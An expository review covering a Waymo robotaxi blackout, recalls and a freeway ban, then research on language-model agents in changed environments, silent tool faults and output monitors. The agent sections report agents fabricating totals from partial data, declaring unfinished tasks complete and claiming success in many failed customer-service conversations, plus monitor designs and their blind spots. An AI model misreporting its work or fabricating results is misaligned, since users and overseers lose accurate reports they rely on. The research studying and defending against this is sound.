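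Then the power fails across the city, and each moving car asks for help twice an hour. The 20 helpers can answer 800 requests an hour between them. If n cars are standing still, the other 800 − n send 2(800 − n) requests an hour. The queue grows until requests arrive only as fast as the helpers can answer them:

2(800 − n) = 800, so n = 400.

Half the fleet is now standing still, and each new request waits about half an hour for an answer. Most of the buildup happens in the first 30 minutes, by which time about 250 cars are stuck. The cars ask for help only four times as often as before, but the number of stuck cars and the wait grow far more than fourfold because requests arrive faster than the helpers can answer them.

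The helpers may also slow down. If traffic jams make each scene harder to judge and an answer takes three minutes, the same calculation leaves 600 of the 800 cars standing still. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculates about another way delays could have compounded. Pictures from the blackout showed Waymo cars blocking other Waymo cars, so helpers may have had to free some before others could move. That would be difficult for a system that treats each car as an independent case.

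Chance fluctuations cancel out in a large fleet, so a company can safely plan for something close to the average. A blackout affects every car at the same time, so its effects don't cancel out, and a bigger fleet needs proportionally more helpers, most of whom have nothing to do on an ordinary day. In the example, 40 helpers would roughly keep up with the blackout, but about 30 of them would normally be idle. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that at a hearing in March 2026, Waymo put its actual remote staff at 70, for about 3,000 cars across the country.

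The other solution is to reduce the number of requests the cars send. Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives every car there the same information, so one person's confirmation that the power is out can replace hundreds of separate checks. Many of those checks were probably unnecessary anyway, since Waymo says its cars can recognise dead signals confidently in most situations. Like false alarms, they used up the helpers' time when it was scarcest.

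Marking a region solves the problem for blackouts, but an earthquake or a mobile network failure would need its own preparation. Smith points out that the cars could not have received any remote help if wireless communications had failed too. The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University sees the blackout as evidence that remote assistance itself needs regulation.

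At the March hearing, Waymo apologised for its poor communication during the blackout and described better staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers. The fire and emergency departments wanted Waymo's software to receive their "avoid the area" notices directly, but Waymo's representative would not commit to that at the hearing. From 1 July 2026, a state law required companies to connect first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds. Three days later, San Francisco had another traffic breakdown involving Waymo cars, and KQED reports that a city supervisor formally asked the company to explain it.

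### Failures that returned after a fix

By November 2026, there was reason to doubt two of the earlier repairs. On 6 November, NHTSA began to examine whether the school-bus update had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents known to the regulator happened after 17 November 2025, by which date Waymo had finished installing the update. This suggests that removing one cause was not enough, though it doesn't show that the original fault survived. The update addressed one reason for passing a stopped bus, and a car might do so for others, such as failing to recognise the bus.

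The construction-zone problem also returned, although every driverless car in the fleet had received the update for it by the end of June. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 on 5 November. In a separate incident on Interstate 280, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing the traffic.

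California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite the earlier corrections (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo responded that nobody was hurt and no car collided with anything at the Route 101 site, then paused freeway rides in its other markets. The ban was the second halt to its California freeway service in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

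Later that month Waymo filed two more recalls, one for cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, and one for cars that fail to stay stopped when police direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet. Waymo was still developing the remedy for closed lanes when it announced the recalls, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

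If "failing to stay stopped" means that the cars stopped first, the hand-signal problem is like the school-bus problem, where a car noticed the reason to stop and then moved off too early. The hand-signal problem also complicates the lesson from the blackout, because police directed traffic at many of the dark intersections that evening. A car that asks for help less often at a dark traffic light will cause fewer jams, but it will more often have to recognise an officer's hand signals without a helper's advice.

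### How these failures compare with the overall safety record

By December 2025, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver. Waymo told the March hearing that in San Francisco they have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers. This is the company's own figure, but a reduction that large would prevent far more harm than the incidents described here are known to have caused. Waymo reported no collisions from either the school-bus fault or the closed-lane problem behind the November recall.

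A car can have a low average crash rate and still perform poorly in rare conditions. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 involves a flood, a closed lane or a dead signal, and that a car is 100 times as likely to crash on such a mile as on an ordinary one. Its overall crash rate would rise by about 1%, which would barely show in the statistics. Crash rates also leave out some kinds of harm. The ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late during the blackout doesn't count as a crash, and neither does a car that drives through a line of cones without hitting anyone.

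## Language-model agents in environments that change without notice

A driverless car does one job, and its engineers can list many of the conditions the job depends on. A language-model agent may get a new job every few minutes, described in a sentence or two, and it works out the steps itself. Those steps rest on assumptions that are usually missing from the instructions, so they are hard to check beforehand.

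At a command line, the agent works in a loop. The language model receives the task as text and returns some reasoning and a command, such as one that lists the files in a folder. An ordinary program called the harness runs the command and adds its output to the text. The model then processes the updated text and returns its next command. The loop ends when the model marks the task complete or reaches a turn limit.

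A language-model agent is much more likely to catch a change than the program in the rusting pendulum example was. Many commands print an error message when they fail, and the model receives that message as input and can run more commands to investigate. It can also report that it is stuck. The typical silent failure is a model reporting that a task is complete when it isn't.

### Breaking one assumption at a time

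Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested how well agents cope when one of their assumptions stops being true. In their example, an agent saves a file in a folder, which works only if the folder accepts new files. If the folder becomes read-only, the same commands fail, but the agent can still finish the task by restoring write access.

Their system, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), makes changes like this automatically. The task's instructions and grader (a script that checks the result) stay the same.

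1. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
2. GPT-5.5 reads these attempts, lists assumptions they relied on that the instructions don't guarantee, and proposes changes that would break them.
3. For each promising change, GPT-5.5 builds the altered environment and writes a solution adapted to it. The adapted solution must pass, and the original reference solution must now fail.
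4. GPT-5.5 attempts the altered task eight times with no hint about the change. At least one attempt must pass.
5. GPT-5.5 reviews these attempts. AGNI drops the task if a successful attempt shows no sign of adapting to the change, or if any attempt tried to cheat the grader.

The checks in steps 3 and 4 matter most, because without them a failure might only mean that the altered task was impossible. The final collection has 345 pairs of original and altered tasks from Endless Terminals, TB-Lite and Terminal-Bench 2. Seven models from five companies attempted each task five times. The table gives their success rates on the original and altered versions.

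| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% → 74.5% | 93.2% → 71.7% | 88.8% → 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% → 61.9% | 65.0% → 39.5% | 75.9% → 46.6% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% → 74.7% | 83.6% → 58.3% | 73.8% → 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% → 74.2% | 70.2% → 49.3% | 66.0% → 54.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% → 29.4% | 52.7% → 17.6% | 28.0% → 13.3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% → 35.5% | 48.3% → 16.6% | 40.0% → 16.6% |
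| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% → 23.6% | 32.4% → 10.3% | 21.1% → 6.9% |

The average drops were 30.7, 26.0 and 16.5 percentage points. The drop on Terminal-Bench 2 was the smallest, partly because several models solved few of its original tasks. Mistral-Large-3 dropped only 14.3 points, but that was about two thirds of its original success rate. Models that did well on the original tasks didn't always adapt well. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini did better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but much worse on the altered ones.

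These figures don't show how often real changes stop agents from working. AGNI keeps only changes that break a known solution, and the researchers chose the final tasks to include changes that were easy, medium and hard for two other models. A different mix would have produced a different average. The results may also overstate GPT-5.5's ability, since AGNI discards altered tasks that GPT-5.5 can't solve.

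### Noticing a problem without finding its cause

One altered task asks the agent to count the log lines that contain the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. AGNI had stored the logs in a different text encoding, which puts a zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search returns a count of zero with no error message. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zeros as suspicious, inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding and got the right counts. In another, the generally stronger GPT-5.5 also treated them as suspicious, but it repeated the search and concluded that the logs contained none of the words.

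Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each turn of the altered runs on Endless Terminals, using labels that correspond closely to noticing a change, diagnosing it and revising the strategy. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 noticed the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 78.5% of runs and revised its strategy in 77.5%. Grok-4.20 diagnosed it in 55.3% and revised in 47.1%, so most of the difference between them arose at diagnosis. Grok-4.20 also repeated an approach that had already failed in 40.7% of its runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5.

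Diagnosing the change before revising their strategy seems to help agents succeed. Depending on the model, 57% to 96% of runs succeeded when agents revised after a diagnosis, compared with 16% to 70% when they revised without one. The runs with a diagnosis may have been easier in other ways, but all seven models succeeded more often with a diagnosis than without.

The labels have some weaknesses. A run counts as revised only if the new method gets past the obstacle, so the revision rate partly measures success. GPT-5.5 also labelled its own runs. Separately, GPT-5.5 ran with a high reasoning setting, while Grok-4.20 ran without extended reasoning. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without extended reasoning and had the smallest drop on Endless Terminals.

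In about a fifth of both models' runs, the agent didn't notice the change, usually because the output gave no clear sign of trouble or the agent didn't treat the sign as unexpected. Agents rarely missed the change by avoiding it, since at least 97% of each model's runs used the altered file, tool or setting.

Next, the researchers added a description of the change to the task instructions, without advice on how to respond. This recovered 71.7% of the lost success on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. With the description, the agent no longer had to notice the change or do most of the diagnosis itself. The remaining 28% or so was lost because the altered environment is harder to work in even when the agent knows about the change.

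More reasoning helped some models. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased GPT-5.4-mini's success on altered tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 22.2% to 35.3%. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, with 74.7%, and fell to 70.8% at high effort.

### A rule that changes partway through

In AGNI's tasks, the environment is already different when the agent arrives. In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that first learn how an environment works and then have to unlearn part of it. They also tested newer models, including GPT-6-Sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash.

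Each of the 256 episodes gives the agent a job, such as scheduling factory work. Each case consists of eight numbers, and the agent picks one of four actions, ordered from weakest to strongest. A hidden rule uses three of these numbers to set the value of each action. The agent handles 12 batches of eight cases and receives a score for each choice. Before each batch, it can invent up to 16 test cases and see what all four actions would earn. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. A different number replaces one of the three that mattered, and the effect of another of the three is reversed.

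The agents' scores contained evidence of the change. On a scale where random choice earns 0 and perfect choice earns 100, the six models that had learned something useful lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. In the last two batches, each still scored 6.9 to 19.2 points below its earlier level.

Just before the change and again at the end, the researchers asked each agent which numbers mattered and in which direction. They then compared the two answers with the three real changes: one number removed, one added and one reversed. The score combines the share of the agent's reported changes that were correct with the share of real changes it reported. For example, an agent that reported only the removal and the addition would score 80%.

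| Model | Score for recognising what changed | Identical answers before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 63.7% | 12.1% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 47.6% | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 44.5% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8% | 29.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10.3% | 44.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3% | 33.3% |

Across all models, the two answers were identical in 36.3% of the episodes where the agent completed both. This is the benchmark's closest measure of how often agents fail to notice the change, but it is imperfect. Agents named exactly the right three numbers only 23.8% of the time before the change, and an agent that never knew a number mattered can't report that it has stopped mattering. An agent may also give a different answer without noticing the change, simply because it has learned more about a part of the rule that stayed the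 same.

Reversals were harder to recognise than replacements. Agents correctly reported 10.8% of the reversals and 33.5% of the individual changes that made up a replacement. Some of the difference arises because an agent had to know the direction both before and after a reversal to get credit for it.

In one episode, a GPT-6-Sol agent collected the right evidence but still missed a reversal. In a factory, a rising production rate favoured weaker interventions before the change and stronger ones after it. The agent tested two cases that differed only in this trend, and the stronger actions became more valuable when the rate was rising. At the end of the episode, it still reported the old direction, although it had correctly identified the replacement. In a real case with a sharply falling rate, it chose the strongest action and lost 0.33 points, when a weaker one would have earned 0.50.

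Forcing agents to run test cases before every batch did not significantly change the average score across seven models. Letting agents keep the full record of earlier cases and results raised it by 10.3 points, and removing the rule change raised it by 5.3. Repeating old test cases was more useful, since a different result for the same case directly reveals a change. Agents that repeated more of them tended to recognise more of what had changed, although DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated the most and still came third.

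### Signals that agents receive and ignore

Whether a signal describes the problem clearly can matter as much as whether the agent receives it. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a small language model to look up places, distances and ticket prices with 12 simulated tools. One learned by imitating successful example runs, and the other by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. The researchers then introduced shifts in the user's wording, the tools, what the tools returned, and the whole subject area.

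In one test, a tool replied that it was obsolete and named a replacement. The reinforcement-learning version kept at least 97% of its normal accuracy, while the imitation version kept between 59% and 79%, depending on the tool. The imitation version often treated the reply as a success and carried on with an invented result. In another test, the tool returned nothing at all, and both versions kept only about 55% to 76% of their accuracy. Reinforcement learning had taught the agent to follow an explicit correction, but it gave no clear advantage when the agent had to infer from an empty result that something was wrong. (A tool that returns a plausible false answer gives even less warning.)

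Other shifts had different effects. When the subject changed from places to medical registration, the reinforcement-learning version kept 96% of its accuracy and the imitation version kept 72%. When the tools had to run in the opposite order from the one in training, both kept about 48%, even though the documentation stated the new order. The tests used one model with seven billion parameters, so the results are better evidence about the two training methods than about the best current agents.

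Agents can also ignore unexpected information that would help them. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete solutions where agents were likely to find them. In AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing email, the help text listed a command described as returning the complete solution. GPT-OSS-120B saw this text in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%. On an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, three models saw a solution file in about 80% of runs and opened or ran it in 37% to 50%.

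An agent might have good reasons to ignore a file containing the solution, since the file could be a trap or using it could be cheating. To check this, the researchers had another model read the agents' reasoning in the runs where they saw the solution and didn't use it. It found no case of an agent suspecting a trap, and in at most 4.9% of cases the agent said it preferred its own approach. Often the reasoning never mentioned the solution, as in 50.0% of these runs for GPT-OSS-120B on Terminal-Bench and 96.8% on a set of software repairs. Written reasoning may leave out some of what influences a model, but a reminder to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant raised GPT-OSS-120B's use of the file from 37% to 53%. This suggests that many agents had not considered using the solution.

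The experiment shows that information can reach an agent's input without affecting its plan. The agents used what they found less often when they had a dedicated tool for editing files, even though the tool improved their overall success. The experiment isn't direct evidence about adapting to change, because it doesn't break any assumption.

### Training on changed environments

Engländer et al. and Lv et al. both suggest that agents learn to ignore surprises from training examples in which every tool does what the agent expects. If so, ordinary training should do little to help agents adapt, and training that includes surprises should help.

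Singh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on ordinary tasks. Its success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on original tasks, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on altered ones. They then replaced half of the training tasks with altered versions of the other half, keeping the total number the same. Success rose to 29.5% on altered tasks and slightly, to 59.8%, on original tasks. On TB-Lite, which came from a different source, success on altered tasks rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

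Success on altered Endless Terminals tasks rose further, to 37.9%, when the model had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Rewarding the labels directly was less useful. One scheme gave extra reward for trying new fixes after a failure if the agent had first labelled a command as diagnosing or revising. The agent then followed 88.2% of failures with one of those labels, up from 31.5%, but its commands failed more than twice as often and its success on altered tasks fell to 25.1%. The reward depended on the labels and commands, not on whether a diagnosis was right.

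Engländer and colleagues tried three training methods, including one that removed files partway through a run and later restored them, but none made agents more likely to use the solutions they found. Singh and colleagues may have had better results because they trained and tested on changes from the same system, so the training closely resembled the test. The small gain on TB-Lite fits that explanation.

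### Whether the agents told anyone

An agent that fails to adapt can still fail visibly, either by saying that it couldn't finish or by reaching the turn limit without declaring the task complete. Singh and colleagues' grader counts those runs as failures, just as it does false declarations of success, so the drops in success measure failures to adapt but not how many of them were silent.

The study's closest measure of silent failure is how often an agent ended the task immediately after a step that had failed or only partly worked. The rate ranged from 11% of runs for Kimi-2.6 to 31% for Mistral-Large-3. This measure may include runs in which the agent admitted the problem in its last message, and it can miss silent failures that follow an apparently successful step. In one run, GPT-5.5 built a login service, checked that the program file existed and declared the task complete without starting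 the program. The program couldn't start because AGNI had added a setting that pointed to a missing file.

In individual runs, some agents declared success despite seeing evidence of failure. One task asked for exactly three files, one for each software release in a list, and AGNI had repeated the list's header line so that a simple script would produce a fourth. GPT-OSS-120B saw four files, attributed the extra one to a blank line, tried to delete a file that didn't exist, saw that there were still four and declared the task complete. In another run, the same model had to repair a package installer. When a test installation failed, it attributed the failure to the Python version without checking and declared the task complete. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

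*AdaExploreBench* shows what agents believe when asked, not what they would volunteer. GPT-6-Luna, which gave identical answers most often, would probably have had little to tell a user about the change. Gemini-3.8-Flash often had something to report, but the test didn't measure whether it would have reported it unprompted. Agents could also abstain on a case and score zero rather than risk the penalty for a bad choice, but none of the benchmark's six main measures records how often they abstained.

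The most direct evidence comes from a test in which Lv and colleagues made a necessary tool fail with no alternative available. The only correct response was to say that the task couldn't be done. The version trained by imitation typically gave an answer without mentioning the error. The version trained by reinforcement learning often acknowledged that the tool seemed to be unavailable, then made up an answer. Users who see only the final answer can't tell these two failures apart. The researchers attribute the reinforcement-learning version's behaviour to its rewards, which were designed as if every problem had a solution and gave it no incentive to abstain.

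The model refused 12.2% of the impossible tasks before imitation training and 0.2% after imitation training on successful runs alone. When 30% of the training data instead contained deliberate disturbances, including fatal errors followed by a refusal, it refused 99.6%. A version trained only on examples of recovering from errors got much better at following a redirection to another tool, but refused only 1.7% of the impossible tasks.

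## Tools that return wrong results without an error

A tool can fail without returning an error. A database might return only half of the matching rows, each of which looks normal, whereas a service that times out sends the agent an error message. Researchers study silent failures through fault injection, deliberately breaking a tool at a chosen point to see how an agent responds. One researcher used this method to measure how often agents notice a bad result, and a separate team measured how often agents go on to give a false answer.

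### Noticing a wrong value

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested agents on 24 tasks from a standard test of tool use, in which agents work with simulated file systems, trading accounts, travel bookings and similar services. Every tool call passed through a layer of code that could introduce one of four faults into one call per trial. Three of the faults produced an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. In the fourth, the call succeeded, but the layer changed a number in the result by 20 to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field before the agent received it. The altered result kept its normal format, and later calls worked properly, so an agent that doubted a value could request it again.

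Six models ran 1,920 trials, including some with no fault. A fault could occur only if the agent made a suitable call, so 1,694 trials were left to analyse. A separate language model read the tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent treated the result as a problem. This judge had no information about which trials contained faults. Its labels matched a human reader's on 86% of the 92 trials that both labelled.

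Agents treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials and plausible wrong values in 58.8%. The rates for the three explicit errors were within one percentage point of each other, although each error calls for a different response. Timeouts and wrong values typically occurred at the same step, so timing doesn't explain the gap between them. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error message than to the content of a result.

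The 58.8% figure makes agents look more perceptive than they are, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the fault-free trials where the tool call had succeeded. Suppose that agents which missed a wrong value still complained at this ordinary rate. If a share d of them really caught the error, then

d + (1 − d) × 0.268 = 0.588, so d ≈ 0.44.

On this estimate, agents caught fewer than half of the wrong values and about 88% of the explicit errors. The figures are also imprecise because there were only 24 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the 58.8% runs from about 46% to 71%.

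Because the agents vary by chance, two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task left the simulated world in the same state only 63.3% of the time. When a tool returned a wrong value, 60.4% of runs matched a fault-free run. Wrong values therefore seem to do little harm by this measure, which excludes what the agent tells the user. For example, an agent that reports a wrong account balance to the user leaves the account itself unchanged, so the measure doesn't count the error.

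Tests that grade the final answer show much more damage. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models continue half-finished e-commerce tasks from records that were identical except for the latest result, which was correct, plausible but wrong, or an explicit failure. Wrong values roughly halved the models' success compared with correct ones, and consistently did more harm than explicit failures.

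### From missing rows to a false total

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave agents real files, databases and a small web server, and injected nine types of fault into 30 tasks. In one run, a tool returned only half of the rows in a table. The agent added them up and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the true total was 48,750. It had added the rows it received correctly, and a reader would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

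The four agents made 2,100 runs in conditions with a fault. A language model that was not one of the agents compared each final answer with the truth and classified it as correct, fabricated (a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact) or an honest failure to answer. The "fabricated" label also covers values that the agent did not invent, such as the 32,000 that one agent reported.

The share of runs that ended in a fabrication ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for the small Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave correct answers almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9% compared with 67.6%) but fabricated more than three times as often, so their success rates alone don't show most of the difference between them.

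The table shows the results by type of fault, with all four agents combined.

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Program exits with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
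| File or resource not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Every agent fabricated most often when a tool returned partial data. The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger, because the fault changed nothing in more than a quarter of the runs where it occurred. For example, the tool may have had only one row to return.

When denied access, agents gave the fewest correct answers but mostly failed honestly. Their success rate was low partly because the set-up stopped them from changing a file's permissions. Lifting this restriction raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate on these tasks from 9.7% to 81.9%, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 0% to 4.2%.

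Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Fault type explained 1.6 times as much of the variation in fabrication as the model did, but the shares were only about 6% and 4%. Most of the variation came from other sources, such as chance and differences between tasks.

### Accepting bad data at first contact

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated less often when they repeatedly retried a broken tool. When a fault was lasting and the agent retried the same visibly failing call three or more times, 7.0% of runs ended in a fabrication and 82.2% in an honest failure. With at most one retry, 20.7% ended in a fabrication. This is the opposite of the pattern we would expect if agents made things up because they had struggled with a broken tool and run short of steps.

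This comparison is weaker than it looks because a call that returns half the rows doesn't visibly fail, so runs with partial data tend to fall into the low-retry group whatever the agent does. Kaynar and colleagues therefore also counted how often agents repeated a call that had returned partial or malformed data. In 554 of 609 such runs (91%), the agent repeated it at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in a fabrication. They use the term "silent ingestion" for when an agent accepts bad data on first receiving it and builds an answer on it.

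An agent that didn't repeat a call may still have doubted the result, since it could have checked the data with another tool. Repeating the call wouldn't have helped much, because these faults returned degraded data every time.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that changed only what the tool returned, keeping the tool and the moment of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, in 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and in 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of its runs with partial data and in none with the message. The message made little difference for Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest agent, which fabricated in 37% of runs with partial data and 33% with the message.

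### When a warning helps

In further trials on two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, Kraishan added a line to the instructions asking the agent to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. Detection rose by 0.6 percentage points for the ordinary version and 2.5 for the version that reasons at length, but neither change was statistically significant. For wrong values alone, detection fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

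An older experiment found that warning models about a faulty tool improved their accuracy. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave five language models arithmetic problems along with the output of a broken calculator, which might return 21, 205 or −25 when the answer was 25. The models often copied the wrong number and made up a justification for it. Among models that reasoned step by step, adding a warning that the tool could be wrong and a request to verify its output raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81%, Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%, and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%.

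Kraishan suggests that the task explains the difference, because the models with the calculator judged a single output, while an agent has to notice an error partway through a longer plan. A model can also check a sum by working it out itself, which it can't do with a customer's account balance.

Warnings can still help in multi-step tasks. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer warning on agents whose tools returned corrupted results. It told the agent to consider whether all the fields were present and the values reasonable, and to stop and report the problem if no tool could do the job. When the corruption affected only one call, the warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 6.75% to 43.25% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.75% to 27.75%. Without corruption, both models succeeded more than 70% of the time. Many of the corrupted results were absurd, such as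 physically impossible values or irrelevant replies, which are much easier to recognise than a price that is 20% too high.

Kaynar and colleagues tried a different instruction, telling agents to report missing data and never to state a value that no tool had returned. The fabrication rate fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, and from 15% to 6% when the system denied access to a file, but it rose from 38% to 40% when the data was partial. As far as an agent can tell, adding up half the rows follows the instruction, because every number it used came from a tool.

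Warnings therefore seem to help when the agent can recognise the error from the result or work out the right answer independently. This explanation fits the results, but the studies used different models and faults, and nobody has tested it directly.

### Two results on reasoning that seem to conflict

Kraishan's six models formed three pairs, each with a model that reasons at length before it responds and an ordinary model from the same family. After a fault, the reasoning models noticed the problem less often than the ordinary ones, by an average of 9.3 percentage points. By contrast, when Kaynar and colleagues removed written reasoning, so that agents output their actions directly, the fabrication rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% with partial data.

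Kraishan compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, which could still write out their thoughts between tool calls. Kaynar and colleagues compared each model with itself, with and without written reasoning. Kraishan's result combines explicit errors with wrong values, so it doesn't show that reasoning models are worse at catching silent faults in particular. The gap between reasoning and ordinary models was 16.6 points for the Qwen pair but only 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek, and the Claude result was not significant under a different analysis.

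The studies also measured different things. Kraishan counted a problem as noticed only if the agent treated it as one in what it wrote next, while Kaynar and colleagues graded the final answer and didn't measure noticing. Under Kraishan's measure, an agent that recognised the problem and worked around it without comment would count as having missed it. This may be part of the explanation, since the reasoning models changed their next action 10.4 points more often than the ordinary ones.

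Kraishan found no significant difference in how often reasoning and ordinary models recovered from a fault. Similarly, in the other experiment, agents answered correctly 45.6% of the time with written reasoning and 45.5% without it, so the additional fabrications must have replaced failures that agents would otherwise have admitted. Written reasoning apparently led agents to admit more of their failures without helping them complete more tasks, and Kraishan's measures couldn't have detected that benefit.

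Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) also found in *Outcome Monitors* that extended reasoning made little difference to success. They ran two DeepSeek V4 models on 80 tasks with silent faults. With extended reasoning, the number of tasks completed fell from 14 to 13 for one model and rose from 13 to 14 for the other.

### A second model that checks the answer

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor around a second, stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Once an error appears, this model reviews each of the agent's steps and can advise the agent, for example, to stop repeating a call that will never work. The monitor also checks the final answer before accepting it.

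In an early version, the second model simply judged whether the final answer was fabricated. It rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones, because it had no way to verify them. The researchers replaced this judgement with four checks, of which the first three are ordinary code:

1. **Grounding.** The code picks out the main values in the answer and looks for them in the tools' outputs. If none of them appears there, it rejects the answer.
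2. **Restatement.** If the answer contains no value that the code can check, the monitor asks the agent to state its result again and checks the new version.
3. **Recalculation.** If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, the code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects the answer if the two differ. This check runs before the first one can reject anything, since a correct total may not appear in any tool's output.
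4. **Drift.** The second model decides whether the answer addresses the question that the task asked.

A rejection comes with advice, and the agent can revise its answer once. This limits the harm when the monitor rejects a correct answer.

With the full monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Fabrications fell for all four agents. Correct answers rose for three of them, but Claude Haiku 4.5 had 5.7 points fewer correct answers and 6.9 points fewer fabrications. With the drift check removed from the monitor, the overall figures were 54.7% correct and 13.4% fabricated. The monitor requires extra computation. It called the second model an average of 6.4 times per run, while the agent took about 11 steps.

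The monitor was least effective against partial data, where fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never intervened in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs, because its step-by-step review starts only after a visible error. The total of 32,000 would also pass all the final checks, because the recalculation uses the same incomplete rows as the agent. Catching the error requires a fact from outside those rows, such as the table's row count. Real scientific databases can also return wrong results without an error, and a harness can enforce checks against outside facts like this one.

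#### Checking each result as it arrives

Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor uses code to check each tool result before the agent uses it. It learns rules from normal runs or public data, for example that prices are positive or that a payment equals the total of the items bought. When a result breaks a rule, the monitor attaches a note that names the problem and lists other tools the agent could try. On tasks from Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, this raised the success rate of four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a separate test, a note that only named the problem had no effect.

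The monitor's rules catch only the kinds of error they describe. Panthi and Abdelfattah injected faults based on real incidents and written by an author who hadn't seen the rules, and the monitor detected about 46% of them. It caught 25 of the 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, such as numbers or dates, but only 6 of the 27 hidden inside plausible text.

Zhang and colleagues also found that agents often failed to recognise a wrong value. Agents that recognised one didn't always fetch the value again, and those that fetched the right value didn't always use it in their answer. A simple checker made agents notice wrong values and fetch them again more often, but improved their final success only a little.

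Remedies for visible faults don't necessarily work on silent ones. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents under 12 types of fault. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's success rate after timeouts from as low as 30% to 100%. When a tool returned outdated data, the same agent succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whichever remedy was used.

### Agents' reports of their own success

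Users often learn how a task went from the agent's closing message. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared such messages with the state of the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, which involved ordinary tasks without injected faults. Agents from eight model families failed in 1,730 of these conversations. They claimed success in 45% of their failures on airline tasks and 48% on retail tasks, for example by announcing a refund that didn't exist.

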